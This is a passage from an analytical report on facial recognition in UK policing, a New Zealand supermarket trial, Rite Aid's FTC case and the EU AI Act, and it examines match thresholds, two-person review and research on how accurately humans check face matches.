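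Critics of the cameras include Big Brother Watch (2025), which points out that police did not want to arrest most of the people flagged. The annual report supports this, recording 962 arrests from 2,077 alerts. Another critic, Garbett (2026), offers her own history of the cameras as an alternative to the Met's report in *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London*. She has also objected that in 2024 the Met scanned nearly two million faces to make 804 arrests, a rate of 0.04%. This rate is a weak argument, because nearly everyone on a street is innocent and no system could lead to the arrest of a large share of them. Her better point is the number of people scanned. Whether 804 arrests justify scanning that many is a political question that accuracy figures cannot settle.

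The High Court settled part of the legal question when it rejected a challenge by Thompson and Big Brother Watch to the Metropolitan Police's policy on live facial recognition. The force's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* stresses that trained officers assess every alert and decide what to do. The ruling concerned whether the policy was lawful, so it doesn't show how many people on the watchlist the cameras miss.

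### Searching the Police National Database

The Police National Database holds about 19 million custody photographs that its users can search by face. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) puts the number of searches at around 25,000 a month. The software comes from the German company Cognitec.

A search begins with a picture of someone police want to identify, usually from CCTV, a phone, a dashcam or a doorbell. The investigator sends it to a trained operator, who runs the search and compares the faces it returns with the original. If the operator thinks one of them is the same person, they send the result to the investigator, who is supposed to check it again and then find other evidence. A match is only "intelligence", which means police may use it as a lead but not as proof of identity. Met staff told auditors that they search the force's own system first, and the national database only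 if that finds nothing.

A miss is easier to notice in a database search than in a live alert system on the street. When a search finds nobody, the investigator still has a crime and a picture of the suspect. They don't know whether the suspect has never been arrested or was wearing a cap, but they can look for another camera that caught the face uncovered, such as one at a bus stop where a robber may well have taken off their sunglasses.

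NPL tested the Cognitec software and found that, at the setting police used, it returned the right person in more than 99% of searches where that person was in the database. That rate depends on the pictures in the test, so an operator shouldn't expect it from a doorbell picture of a man in a hood.

### The threshold that went up and came down

The same tests showed that the software was more likely to return the wrong people for some groups than for others. The Home Office says this happened in "a limited set of circumstances". POST reports a higher rate of false positives for Black and Asian faces. In 2025 tests of one system that police use, the rate was highest for Black women, at 9.9% with a threshold of 0.8.

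Police first responded by raising the match threshold. Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* (2026) reports that this reduced the number of wrong matches, but also of successful ones. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, told chief constables about the change in November 2024. Officers complained, and the Council lowered the threshold before the end of the month.

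Raising the match threshold removes the weakest matches first, and the right person is often a weak match when the image is blurred or dark, or the face is partly covered. A suspect with a scarf over his chin may still look more like his own custody photograph than anyone else's, but score just below the higher threshold. The search then returns nobody, and he has evaded recognition without any special equipment, whereas a lower threshold would have put him on the list for an operator to check.

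Police defend the lower threshold by arguing that a wrong match does little harm if a trained operator and an investigator both examine it and nobody acts without other evidence, while a missed match might leave a rapist free. The Metropolitan Police add that searching by face saves staff from looking through pictures by hand, which is slow and not obviously fairer.

The argument against the lower threshold is that it harms some groups more than others. Each wrong match presents an innocent person to an investigator as a possible suspect, and at the lower threshold more of these people are Black or Asian. The software also selects faces that resemble the suspect's, so operators must check the comparisons people are most likely to get wrong. POST cites a warning from Amnesty International that biased technology makes existing racial discrimination worse.

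Police could have used both thresholds, keeping the higher one for ordinary results and showing anything between the two as a borderline match. Each borderline match would have carried a warning and a rule that investigators must have independent evidence before approaching the person. The man in the scarf would still have appeared on the screen. This approach would have meant more work, and it would have been useful only if investigators followed the rule.

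As a long-term solution, the Home Office has bought replacement software made by the French company Idemia, which it says police can use at settings with no significant difference between groups. If that holds up in practice, police will no longer have to choose between catching more suspects and treating groups equally. They will still have to choose a match threshold, and some suspects wearing hats will still score below it.

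### Does anyone check the matches?

The argument for the lower threshold depends on human review, so it matters whether that review happens. In November 2025 the Home Secretary commissioned the police inspectorate (HMICFRS) to examine this, and Biometric Update describes its 2026 report. Inspectors found that investigators did not always look for other evidence before acting on a possible match. With more than 300,000 searches a year, even a small share of such cases would affect many people.

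Training was uneven. In a Home Office survey of 779 users of the database, about 13% of those eligible, nearly two-thirds couldn't remember any training on face recognition in the past year. About a third either thought that a match met the legal standard for identification evidence or weren't sure. An investigator who thinks a match meets that standard has little reason to look for more evidence. Those who responded may not be typical, but it seems unlikely that the 87% who didn't were better informed.

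Inspectors couldn't be certain whether the software's bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests. POST reports that retrospective recognition was involved in the wrongful arrest of an Asian man in January 2026. One case can't show how often this happens, and the forces' records don't seem good enough to show it either.

Forces also generally couldn't show from their records that the searches had improved their results. Two forces made more than 25,000 searches each in the year to March 2026, while several made fewer than a thousand. Critics can reasonably ask why police search so often without having measured the benefit. The inspectors, however, suspect that some forces use the technology too little, and an earlier report from the same inspectorate had urged police to search more. Neither view can be confirmed without better records.

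The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, has audited the Met's use of both systems. Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition* counts 18 recommendations for retrospective searches, including all three that the ICO marked "urgent", and 11 for live recognition. The live street cameras nonetheless get nearly all the public attention. Auditors found that the Met's data protection officer seemed "detached" from overseeing the retrospective searches. They also could not confirm that investigators followed the rules on how long to keep the pictures they searched with.

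For live facial recognition, the Met did not refresh officers' training or officially record who had completed it, so it can't easily prove that trained officers assess every alert. The ICO still rated both systems "reasonable" overall, which means that the right procedures exist but need improvement. Police can fairly cite this rating in their favour, although a data protection audit doesn't test whether a reviewer can tell two faces apart.

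ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) reports that Essex Police had paused their live cameras before the auditors arrived, after finding possible problems with accuracy and bias. By contrast, after the 2024 findings about the national database, the National Police Chiefs' Council told chief constables about an increase in the threshold and lowered it again in the same month.

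The inspectorate wants the National Police Chiefs' Council to decide by the end of 2027 what forces must record about their searches. At a minimum, this should include how many searches returned a possible match, how many of those the operator rejected, and what other evidence the investigator had before acting. With almost no extra work, forces could also record whether something covered the face in the original picture. Police would then know how often a hat or sunglasses defeat a search, which they do not currently know for either system.

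## New Zealand supermarkets: a trial with two reviewers per alert

Foodstuffs North Island, whose franchise covers more than 300 shops in New Zealand, tested live face recognition in 25 of its stores for seven months in 2024. The stores used it to look for people who had caused serious trouble there before. Two trained supermarket employees had to agree on a match before anyone acted on it. British Transport Police also have two people check an alert before an officer approaches anyone.

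According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Inquiry into Foodstuffs North Island trial use of facial recognition technology*, the cameras made 225,972,004 scans and raised 1,742 alerts between 8 February and 7 September, and staff confirmed 1,208 of those alerts. That is about 42,000 scans per store per day, but the total includes repeat scans of the same customers, so it isn't the number of people the system checked.

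Staff did not confirm 534 alerts, or 31%. This is the best available estimate of the share they rejected, but it may be too high, since some customers could have left before two people had checked the alert. For comparison, the Metropolitan Police counted ten false alerts among 2,077. Part of the gap may come from the watchlist pictures, because police use custody photographs while the shops use stills from their own CCTV.

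Each store had about 70 alerts over the 213 days, or roughly one every three days.

### What the two reviewers saw

Authorised staff received alerts on a handheld device about the size of a smartphone. interest.co.nz's *Facial recognition technology trial reduced violence in supermarkets* describes the pictures as extreme close-ups, with no hair or clothing visible. The Commissioner found that this made it harder for staff to identify people and locate them in the shop. A reviewer could correctly match two close-ups of a man, then approach someone else because the screen hadn't shown what the man was wearing. The Commissioner recommended larger images, and immediate warnings to staff when someone skips a step.

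Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial Recognition Technology Privacy Impact Assessment Report* (2026), which describes how the stores work now, gives no time limit for the check. In practice, staff have until the customer leaves. Staff learn to check the CCTV footage carefully, which takes longer than comparing two faces on a small screen.

Staff take no action unless both reviewers confirm the match. The same rule applied during the trial, according to the company's press release on Scoop, *Foodstuffs North Island’s Facial Recognition Trial Ends*. This protects innocent customers from one careless employee, but it also protects an offender whom either reviewer fails to recognise.

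The stores now also use the two-person rule when adding someone to the watchlist. Two employees must confirm that the person meets the criteria and that the picture is good enough. This check may be as valuable as the one on alerts, because a bad picture can cause false alerts for as long as it stays on the list, which may be two years for an offender.

### Nine wrong people, or more

When the trial ended, the company reported one well-known misidentification and four cases in which staff had to speak to a customer before they could establish who the customer was. The independent evaluation by the research firm Scarlatti later found that staff had approached the wrong person in nine cases, which Foodstuffs acknowledges in *Facial recognition trial reduces harm by 16%, justifies use*. Staff asked two of the nine to leave, according to RNZ's *New Zealand* (2025). The AI Incident Database's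 *Foodstuffs* page records that a Māori woman was falsely accused of trespassing at the New World Westend supermarket in April 2024.

About half of all alerts led to an approach, so nine mistakes is about 1% of some 870 approaches. Consumer NZ's *Foodstuffs North Island’s facial recognition trial* points out that staff didn't speak to the other half of the people flagged, so the true number of mistakes may well be higher. Staff confirmed 1,208 matches, so at least 330 or so people whom two employees had "recognised" never had a chance to dispute the match.

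The records were also poor. Mary Sagen, a critic of the trial, goes through the inquiry report's figures in a guest post, *Serious accuracy issues identified in Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*. In up to 13 cases, she writes, staff approached someone without two people having checked the match, or discovered afterwards that they had the wrong person. In another 104 cases, the notes were unclear. She adds these to get 117 "potential" failures, which goes too far, because an unclear note doesn't mean that the check failed. But in 31 of the 104 cases, staff definitely approached someone and didn't record whether the match was right. If ten of those matches were wrong, there would be 19 misidentifications instead of nine.

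Sagen also quotes the evaluator's judgement that face recognition had most likely led staff to approach people wrongly more often, simply because they were approaching more people. Guards who rely on memory also make mistakes, but few shops count those mistakes.

The evidence on race is weaker still. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *FRT Inquiry* (2025) warns that the software lacks training data for New Zealand's population, so nobody can be completely confident that it treats Māori and Pacific people fairly. But Foodstuffs North Island's *FSNI Facial Recognition Trial Factsheet* (2026) tells customers that the software was trained on images of people similar to the New Zealand population. Neither document supports its statement with error rates for each group, and nine known mistakes are too few to calculate them.

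### From 90% to 92.5%

During the trial, the stores raised the match threshold from 90% to 92.5%, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Supermarket trial of FRT inquiry results announced*. Biometric Update's *New Zealand’s privacy watchdog okays Foodstuffs facial recognition trial* reports that they did so because two misidentifications had harmed the customers involved. The stores have since raised the threshold to 93%, and the Commissioner has suggested that a permanent system might need 94%.

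The company calls its setting "an accuracy level of 93%", but the number is a similarity score from the stores' software, Imagus, made by the Australian company Vix Vizion. It is not the percentage of alerts that are correct. Every alert in the trial scored at least 90%, yet staff confirmed only 69% of them.

A higher threshold should reduce false alerts, but the trial can't show by how much, because the stores also improved their watchlist pictures, tightened the checking rules and retrained staff. According to Sagen, the inquiry report found that the company should have looked for low-quality images before the trial began, and listed this failure among four causes of one serious misidentification. A blurred face can resemble many people, so replacing the worst pictures may have helped more than raising the threshold by 2.5 points, and it would not have made the system miss more offenders.

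### Offenders in hats and masks

The inquiry noted that lighting, movement and anything covering the face could affect accuracy. The company's 2026 assessment doesn't mention masks, hats or sunglasses. It says offenders may change their appearance, but only to explain why guards can't rely on memory. A cap and a medical mask can also prevent the system from identifying someone, and the assessment has no procedure for customers whose faces are hidden from the camera.

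It also doesn't estimate how many listed people the cameras missed. The system deletes every unmatched face within 60 seconds, so staff can't check later. Watchlist pictures taken from CCTV pose a further difficulty, because a man who wore a hood when he threatened a cashier may be wearing it in his picture.

The stores could easily count some misses. They already identify offenders after an offence, and they attribute 58% of recorded crime in the face recognition stores from 2023 to 2025 to repeat offenders. For each such incident, an employee could check whether the offender was on the store's watchlist at the time and whether the system had raised an alert. If a listed offender had triggered no alert, the CCTV footage would show what they were wearing. This method would overlook listed people who came in and committed no offence, but shops worry least about them.

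The system can be useful despite its misses. Scarlatti estimated that it reduced serious harm by 16% during the trial, about half through staff approaching offenders and the rest through deterrence. Deterrence can work even on people the camera would miss, as long as they don't know that. The company now estimates a 13% reduction over the whole period to July 2026, or about 369 serious incidents avoided. Sagen objects that the comparison stores stopped reporting regularly, so the study mostly compared the same stores over time. This makes the estimates less certain, because crime in a shop can fall for other reasons.

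### Rite Aid

The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition with far fewer safeguards, according to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. The FTC alleges that the chain secretly ran a system from 2012 to 2020 to find potential shoplifters, CBS News reports. Rite Aid hired two companies to help build a database of tens of thousands of images, including some from security cameras, employees' phones and news stories. Many of the images were of poor quality, and the system produced thousands of false alerts.

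In its 2023 complaint, the FTC alleged that Rite Aid failed to test the software's accuracy before or after introducing it and didn't enforce its own standards for image quality. Training mostly covered how to use the website and add new faces. In its guidance to other businesses, the FTC says the training materials covered false alerts briefly or not at all. Rite Aid didn't track how often alerts were wrong but kept telling employees to act on them.

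Manatt's *FTC Bans Rite Aid From Using AI Facial Recognition* reports that, in one case, Rite Aid's system matched a Black woman to a picture that employees had described as showing "a white lady with blonde hair". Employees called the police and asked her to leave before they realised the mistake. The FTC also alleged that Rite Aid concentrated the system in stores whose customers were likely to be Black, Asian or Latino, although about 80% of its stores were in areas where white people were the largest group.

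Rite Aid settled, so no court tested these allegations. The company said that it "fundamentally" disagreed with them and that they concerned a pilot programme, according to Supermarket News. Under the settlement, it may not use face recognition for five years. Inside Privacy's *Rite Aid Settles FTC Allegations Regarding Use of Facial Recognition Technology* adds that it must set up a monitoring programme if it later wants to use such systems for certain purposes. The FTC says Rite Aid must also tell customers clearly about any biometric surveillance, delete biometric information within five years, and protect the data it keeps. Outside assessors must check its data security, and its chief executive must certify each year that the company is complying.

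### Why the outcomes differed

The figures don't establish that Rite Aid's software raised far more false alerts per store than the New Zealand system. The 534 unconfirmed alerts in New Zealand come to about 21 per store in seven months. The FTC's figure for Rite Aid is thousands of false alerts across hundreds of stores over eight years, which could be fewer per store. That figure may be a large undercount, since Rite Aid didn't keep track, but poor matching alone may not explain the harm.

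What employees did after an alert is a more likely explanation. The New Zealand stores dropped hundreds of alerts because staff weren't satisfied that the faces matched. An employee who had compared the two faces in Manatt's example would surely have dropped that alert too. The case supports having a first reviewer who compares the faces properly, but it provides little evidence on whether a shop needs a second.

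Record-keeping probably mattered too. Foodstuffs' records had gaps, but the company knew about its worst mistakes within months and changed the system in response. Both companies had poor watchlist pictures, so those don't distinguish the two cases very well.

The effects of the other differences can't be separated. Face recognition software improved greatly between 2012 and 2024. Each New Zealand store also searched only its own watchlist, and the Privacy Commissioner was monitoring the trial, so managers had good reason to be careful. A shop that copies the two-person rule without the short watchlist, the newer software or the regulator's monitoring can't assume it will get the same results.

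### Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act

Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act will require two-person confirmation for remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance by comparing them with a database, typically without their active involvement. This includes watchlist cameras in shops, where other laws allow them. The requirement does not cover verification, such as a phone's face unlock.

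An organisation may not act on an identification from such a system until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The Act's preamble allows them to work for different organisations, and one may be the person operating the system. To avoid unnecessary delay, it also suggests that an automatic log of the two checks can be enough.

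Systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum are exempt from the two-person requirement only where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Shops have no such exemption. The requirement was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but this year's amendments to the Act postponed it to 2 December 2027.

The rule concerns identifications, so it shouldn't prevent one guard from asking a customer to take off their sunglasses after an accessory flag. If the new picture matches somebody on the watchlist, two people have to check that match.

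### How much the second reviewer adds

The benefit of a second reviewer depends on whether the two make different mistakes. Suppose each wrongly confirms a false alert with probability $e$, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between their mistakes, from 0 (independent) to 1 (always the same). The chance that both wrongly confirm the alert is

$$e^2+\rho\,e(1-e)$$

If each reviewer is wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, a false alert gets past both 4% of the time. This rises to 12% if their errors have a correlation of 0.5, and to 20% if the correlation is 1, which is the same as having one reviewer.

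The two reviewers are unlikely to be completely independent. Both look at the same two pictures, so pictures that mislead one will often mislead the other. As in the police checks, both also know that the system has declared a match. Inside FMCG (2024) mentions research suggesting that people can inherit bias from an AI system's decisions, and warns against relying on improvised human judgement when staff are stressed and fear violence. Rank can reduce independence further, because a new security guard may not want to contradict a store manager who has just confirmed the match.

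The reviewers' independence can't be determined from the trial's totals. Suppose all 534 unconfirmed alerts were false and the nine known mistakes got past two reviewers. The pairs then wrongly confirmed nine of 543 false alerts, or 1.7%. Two independent reviewers who were each wrong 13% of the time would produce this result, but so would two who always agreed and were wrong 1.7% of the time. A store could find out how independent its reviewers are by having each employee record an answer before seeing the other's. This would also make the checks more independent and fit the EU's requirement that they be separate.

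Two reviewers can also reject more correct matches than one. If each recognises a listed offender 90% of the time, independent reviewers both confirm him only 81% of the time. Reviewers who tend to agree will miss fewer offenders but let through more false alerts.

The second check took little extra staff time in the New Zealand trial. If each check took a minute, it added about 70 minutes of work per store over the whole trial. A busier site can have the second person check only the alerts that the first has confirmed. With 100 alerts a day and a minute per check, the second reviewer would then spend 70 minutes a day if the first confirmed 70 alerts, or five minutes if the first confirmed five. Having both people check at the same time is quicker for each alert, but takes the second reviewer 100 minutes a day regardless of how many alerts are false.

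For a small shop, the harder problem is having two trained people available. If one is at lunch when an alert arrives, the other has to wait, and the person on the watchlist may leave before anyone can confirm who they are.

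## Experiments on how well people review face matches

A second reviewer is useful only if people can tell similar-looking strangers apart. Edakoth and colleagues (2026) tested this with 801 members of the public, who judged pairs of strangers that commercial face recognition software had confused. Reviewers of watchlist alerts do the same kind of task, because the only innocent people they see are those the software scored as similar to someone on the list.

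### Reviewing the software's mistakes

The researchers compared passport-style photographs of about 2,100 people using four commercial algorithms. For each algorithm, they found the match thresholds that gave a false match rate (FMR) of one in 1,000, one in 10,000, one in 100,000 and one in a million. These four thresholds formed three intervals, and from each the researchers took the three highest-scoring pairs of different people. Defining the intervals by false match rate let them compare algorithms that score faces on unrelated scales.

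Each reviewer saw 12 pairs selected with one algorithm. Nine pairs showed different people, and three showed the same person on different days. The reviewers had no training and no time limit, and most finished within ten minutes. They answered on a seven-point scale of certainty. In the results below, "I am not sure" counts as "different people".

| Pairs | Share that reviewers judged to be the same person |
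|---|---|
| Different people, FMR between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 | 8.5% |
| Different people, FMR between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 | about 10% |
| Different people, FMR between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million | 21% |
| Same person | 67% |

Reviewers rejected a third of the same-person pairs, even though all of these pairs had higher similarity scores than any of the different-person pairs. Shop staff with the same error rate would miss a third of the offenders the system correctly recognised. These were unusually hard cases, though, because the researchers had chosen the lowest-scoring correct matches that still passed the strictest threshold.

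Edakoth and colleagues report that detection of false matches fell from 91.5% to 79% at the strictest setting, which means the share wrongly accepted more than doubled. In their discussion, they incorrectly write that detection itself fell by more than half.

### Why a stricter threshold leaves harder errors

If a system makes 10 million comparisons between different people at a false match rate of one in 1,000, it produces 10,000 false matches. Raising the threshold until the rate is one in 100,000 leaves 100. This removes the 9,900 pairs with the lowest scores, which are mostly the ones a person would find easiest to reject, so the reviewer is left with the lookalikes.

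Edakoth and colleagues present this as an unintended consequence of strict settings, and it is a good reason not to assume that reviewers will catch nine errors out of ten. But stricter settings still reduce the total number of errors. At the rates in the table, reviewers would wrongly accept roughly 890 of the 10,000 false matches at the looser setting. At the stricter setting, they would accept about 19 of the 90 pairs in the tested range. Even if they also accepted all ten pairs that were too similar for the study to include, the total would be 29. Innocent people are therefore much safer under the strict threshold, although reviewers are more likely to accept each false match that remains.

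The four algorithms had similar error rates, but people caught some algorithms' mistakes more easily than others'. In the strictest interval, the published statistics imply that reviewers wrongly accepted about 17% of the pairs from two algorithms, 24% from another and 29% from the worst. The researchers suggest that this depends on how far an algorithm relies on the same facial features as people do. If both rely on the shape of the eyes, both will wrongly match two strangers with similar eyes. An operator that plans to use human reviewers would then do better with software whose mistakes are obvious to people.

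These results are not yet enough to choose a vendor. The comparison in the strictest interval involves three pairs per algorithm, and some pairs appeared in more than one set, so one pair of extraordinary lookalikes could account for much of the difference. The study used only 39 pairs, and the 67% figure comes from just six. Having 801 reviewers makes the result for each pair precise but does little to show how typical the pairs were. An operator could run a better test for its own purposes by showing staff 50 or 100 false matches from the product it wants to buy.

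The conditions also differed from real work. All the photographs were high quality, and reviewers didn't see the algorithm's decision. Three quarters of the pairs showed different people, which may have encouraged reviewers to answer "different". A search among millions of faces will also find closer lookalikes than a search among 2,100. Edakoth and colleagues expect trained examiners to do better than their volunteers, but other experiments show that this depends on the kind of training and experience.

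### Passport officers did no better than students

*Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) tested people who use such software at work. The Australian Passport Office searches its photographs for each new applicant's face to find people who already hold a passport under another name. In the experiment, the software picked the eight most similar faces from a database of more than a million. In half the lists, the researchers replaced one of the eight with an older photograph of the applicant. Participants had 18 seconds to pick out the applicant's photograph or say that it wasn't there.

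The 24 passport staff who reviewed such lists as part of their job were right 48.1% of the time, compared with 47.6% for a group of 48 students and other members of the public. Seven specialist facial examiners, who spent much of their day on detailed comparisons, were right 69.1% of the time. Staff who had been in the job longer did no better than newcomers.

Someone who answered "not there" every time would have scored 50%, slightly more than the review staff, but would never have caught a fraud. An operator therefore needs to know how often a reviewer finds the right person and how often they pick a wrong one, rather than just an overall score. The examiners did better mainly because they picked fewer wrong people. When the applicant was in the list, they were as likely as everyone else to say that nobody matched, which is the mistake that helps an evader.

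The task was hard partly because the two pictures of each adult were taken nearly ten years apart on average. In a separate experiment with 36 students, accuracy was 45.1% for adult faces and 39.0% for children's faces, which change faster. A shop with a clear picture of an offender from last month has an easier task.

People also make mistakes when they compare a photograph with someone in front of them. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, White, Kemp and colleagues (2014) had passport officers compare photographs with the people presenting them. The officers accepted 14% of the fraudulent photographs, and in other tests they were no more accurate than students. An officer who stops someone in the street should therefore use questions and documents to establish the person's identity, rather than look at the face again.

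Longer lists make review even harder. In *Humans and algorithms for facial recognition*, Heyer, Semmler and Hendrickson (2018) tested inexperienced and experienced reviewers and found that lists of 100 images led to more false alarms and fewer correct identifications. Reviewers also took longer and felt less confident. Those who answered correctly usually did so quickly, while those who searched without success tended to end up guessing.

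An evasion accessory may push the right person from first place to fortieth, so an investigator who sees only eight candidates will miss him. Extending the list to 100 includes him, but the investigator may still overlook him or pick one of the 99 others. A longer list is therefore best kept for cases where there is no picture without the accessory.

### Disguises, sunglasses and masks

In most face-matching experiments, the people in the photographs aren't trying to deceive anyone. Noyes and Jenkins (2019), in *Deliberate disguise in face identification*, asked 26 volunteers, mostly early-career researchers in a psychology department, to disguise themselves however they liked, but without hats, scarves, masks or anything else they would have to remove for a passport check. The best disguises won £50. Volunteers tried to look unlike their own work photographs in the evasion disguises, and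 like another person's photograph in the impersonation disguises.

Thirty students then judged whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. Evasion reduced their accuracy by 35 percentage points, and impersonation reduced it by nine. An evader can succeed by changing almost anything, such as hair colour, make-up or a beard, while an impersonator's changes have to make them look more like a particular person.

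Warning people about disguise made no significant difference. When the researchers explained the whole experiment to another 30 students beforehand, evasion still reduced accuracy by 28 points. Knowing the faces helped much more. Thirty friends and colleagues of the volunteers detected nearly all the impersonations, and evasion reduced their accuracy by only 11 points. So a guard who has dealt with a shoplifter several times may recognise him in a wig when a stranger with his photograph would not. A shop can ask the employee who knows the offender, but few people can know thousands of faces on a police watchlist.

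Coverings add a different difficulty because they hide part of the face. According to *Face masks versus sunglasses*, people usually get 80% to 90% of simple face pairs right, but glasses and sunglasses reduce accuracy, particularly when they appear in only one of the two photographs. This is normal at a watchlist camera, where the enrolled picture shows a bare face and the new one may show someone in sunglasses.

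In *Surgical face masks impair human face matching performance for familiar and unfamiliar faces*, Carragher and Hancock (2020) found that surgical masks greatly reduced matching accuracy, whether one or both faces were masked. The loss was similar for familiar and unfamiliar faces. Knowing someone may therefore help less when they wear a mask than when they wear a wig, perhaps because a mask hides some of the features we use to recognize people.

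Sunglasses may be a bigger problem than masks when staff have to remember a face. In *Face masks are less effective than sunglasses in masking face identity*, researchers digitally added both to photographs of Chinese men, tested people's memory for the faces, and found that sunglasses hid identity better. This result is more relevant to a guard who has memorised pictures of banned customers than to a reviewer comparing two images on a screen.

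### What happens when the screen already says "match"

Reviewers usually know what the software decided when they judge a pair of faces. *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020) tested how much a displayed decision affects people's judgments, using 376 paid volunteers from Maryland. Some saw only the two faces. Others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", supposedly from a computer or another human. For each pair, half of these volunteers saw one label and half saw the opposite label, so the labels contained no useful information.

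Volunteers wrongly accepted 25% of strangers when shown the label "same person", compared with 17% under the opposite label and 19% with no label. It made no difference whether the label supposedly came from a computer or a human, even though more volunteers had said they distrusted other people's judgement than a computer's.

To explain this result, the researchers separated a reviewer's ability to tell faces apart from their willingness to say "same". If $H$ is the share of same-person pairs that the reviewer accepts and $F$ the share of different-person pairs, the two measures are

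$$d' = z(H)-z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H)+z(F)\,]$$

The function $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher $d'$ means the reviewer tells faces apart better, and a higher $c$ means they demand more similarity before accepting a match. The labels had no clear effect on $d'$, but $c$ was 0.22 lower with the label "same person" than with "different people". The volunteers seem to have examined the faces equally well in both cases, but needed less similarity to accept a match when the label was "same person".

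*COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions on human decisions* (Barragan, Howard and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with digital masks over one face in each pair. In the table, the last two rows for each measure of acceptance are the ones to compare with the unmasked results.

| Experiment | Label | Different-person pairs accepted | Same-person pairs accepted |
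|---|---|---|---|
| Howard and colleagues, no masks | None | 19% | 70% |
| Howard and colleagues, no masks | "Different" | 17% | 66% |
| Howard and colleagues, no masks | "Same" | 25% | 72% |
| Barragan and colleagues, no masks | "Different" | 16% | 75% |
| Barragan and colleagues, no masks | "Same" | 21% | 82% |
| Barragan and colleagues, one mask | "Different" | 13% | 52% |
| Barragan and colleagues, one mask | "Same" | 33% | 59% |

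Masks more than doubled the label's influence, from a shift of 0.21 in $c$ to 0.45. When one face was masked, reviewers accepted a third of the pairs that showed different people but were labeled as the same person. They were just as confident in their answers as reviewers who saw unmasked faces, so an operator can't expect staff to notice when they are relying on the software.

This is a serious problem for systems that send difficult cases to people, because covered faces are especially likely to be among those cases and are also the faces on which reviewers' judgement depends most on the software's result. A reviewer may appear to provide an independent check while mostly repeating that result.

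A real alert on a masked face will be right more often than the random labels in this experiment. Barragan and colleagues point out that masks mainly cause software to miss correct matches and add few false ones. The label "different people" is therefore the more worrying one for evasion. Reviewers who saw it accepted only 52% of masked same-person pairs. An investigator who sees "no match" beside a masked suspect's picture is even less likely to recognise him.

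In a further experiment with 497 volunteers, the researchers told people that the software was right either 65% or 95% of the time, although its labels were in fact right half the time. The label's influence fell to a shift of 0.16 in the 65% group and 0.25 in the 95% group. Telling staff that the software makes mistakes therefore seems to help, although the comparison is between two separate groups of volunteers, and the reduction was statistically clear only for the 65% group.

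Copying this in practice could backfire. About 199 in 200 of the Metropolitan Police's alerts are correct, and an officer who learns this has good reason to trust the next one. It would be more useful to tell officers how often alerts are wrong when the face is partly covered, but the force would have to measure that separately.

When software can't decide whether two faces match, it is safer to display "unresolved" than to force the score into a yes or no. Fysh and Bindemann tested an "unresolved" label in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (2018). Across three experiments, people who saw this label were right on 74% to 88% of same-person pairs but only 40% to 69% of different-person pairs. These results are poor, but they were generally better than those of people who saw a wrong label.

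### Rare cases, short deadlines and long shifts

Experiments usually include plenty of both matching and mismatched pairs, but the pairs staff see at work are nearly all of one kind. White, Dunn and colleagues cite an estimate that about one passport application in 400 is fraudulent. They also cite laboratory work in which people were worse at detecting mismatches when these made up only 10% of the pairs. They suspect that staff perform substantially worse at work than in the experiment White, Dunn and colleagues ran.

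A calculation shows why rare cases can have such a large effect. A reviewer who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should demand stronger evidence for the rarer answer. If a share $p$ of cases are of the rare kind, the best value of $c$ is

$$c = \frac{1}{d'}\,\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$$

For the hardest pairs in the 2026 experiment, $d'$ was 1.24. A reviewer with that ability would catch 73% of targets if half of all cases were targets, but only 12% if one case in ten were. The 12% is a worst case, since people usually adjust much less than the optimal amount given by the formula. Still, a reviewer can make few mistakes overall and miss most targets.

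The mistake a reviewer tends to make depends on what they usually see, so the same employee could make opposite mistakes in different jobs. Police reviewers see almost nothing but correct alerts, so they may get used to confirming them. Someone who reviews accessory flags sees almost nothing but innocent customers, so they may start clearing everyone.

White, Dunn and colleagues suggest putting known matches into the candidate lists that staff review. Without them, an employer can hardly measure how many frauds each person catches. The passport staff averaged 60 lists a day. If one list in 400 contained a fraud, an officer would see one about every seven working days and 50 in well over a year. With two test cases a day, the employer would have 50 results in five weeks, and the officer would also see these rare cases more often.

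Long sessions seem to cause a similar drift. Fysh and Bindemann, in *Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching accuracy* (2017), describe earlier studies in which observers became steadily worse at detecting mismatched faces. At a passport desk, an impostor would then have a better chance of getting through at the end of an officer's shift than at the beginning.

Comparing White, Dunn and colleagues' two experiments gives a rough check on how deadlines and long sessions affect accuracy. Students who reviewed 300 lists with no time limit were right about 42% of the time, and the untrained group who reviewed 180 lists with the 18-second limit were right 47.6% of the time. The six-point gap could come from differences between the groups or the photographs, so it isn't a reliable measure of fatigue, but it gives no sign that the deadline reduced accuracy.

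Eighteen seconds may have been long enough. The students without a limit averaged about ten seconds per list, and reviewers in Barragan and colleagues' experiments took 10 to 14 seconds per pair. *Tackling Face Verification Edge Cases* (Knoche and Rigoll, 2023), a study of combining human and machine certainty, reports about 11 seconds. A guard who must decide before a customer reaches the escalator may have less time. Edakoth and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which time pressure made people rely more on automation, so a rushed guard may be slower to notice that the software is wrong.

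An operator can check whether its own reviewers tire by comparing their accuracy on test pairs early and late in the shift. It needs about 300 answers from each period to have a good chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 70%. Ten reviewers who each judged two test pairs early and two late in each shift would provide these in 15 shifts.

### Choosing and training reviewers

The cheapest way to improve accuracy is probably to choose reviewers who are good at the task. Individual passport officers in the 2015 experiment scored from 20% to 85%. Each officer judged 180 lists, so luck alone would rarely move a score by more than seven or eight points. Employers can identify good reviewers by testing them, but not by looking at their length of service.

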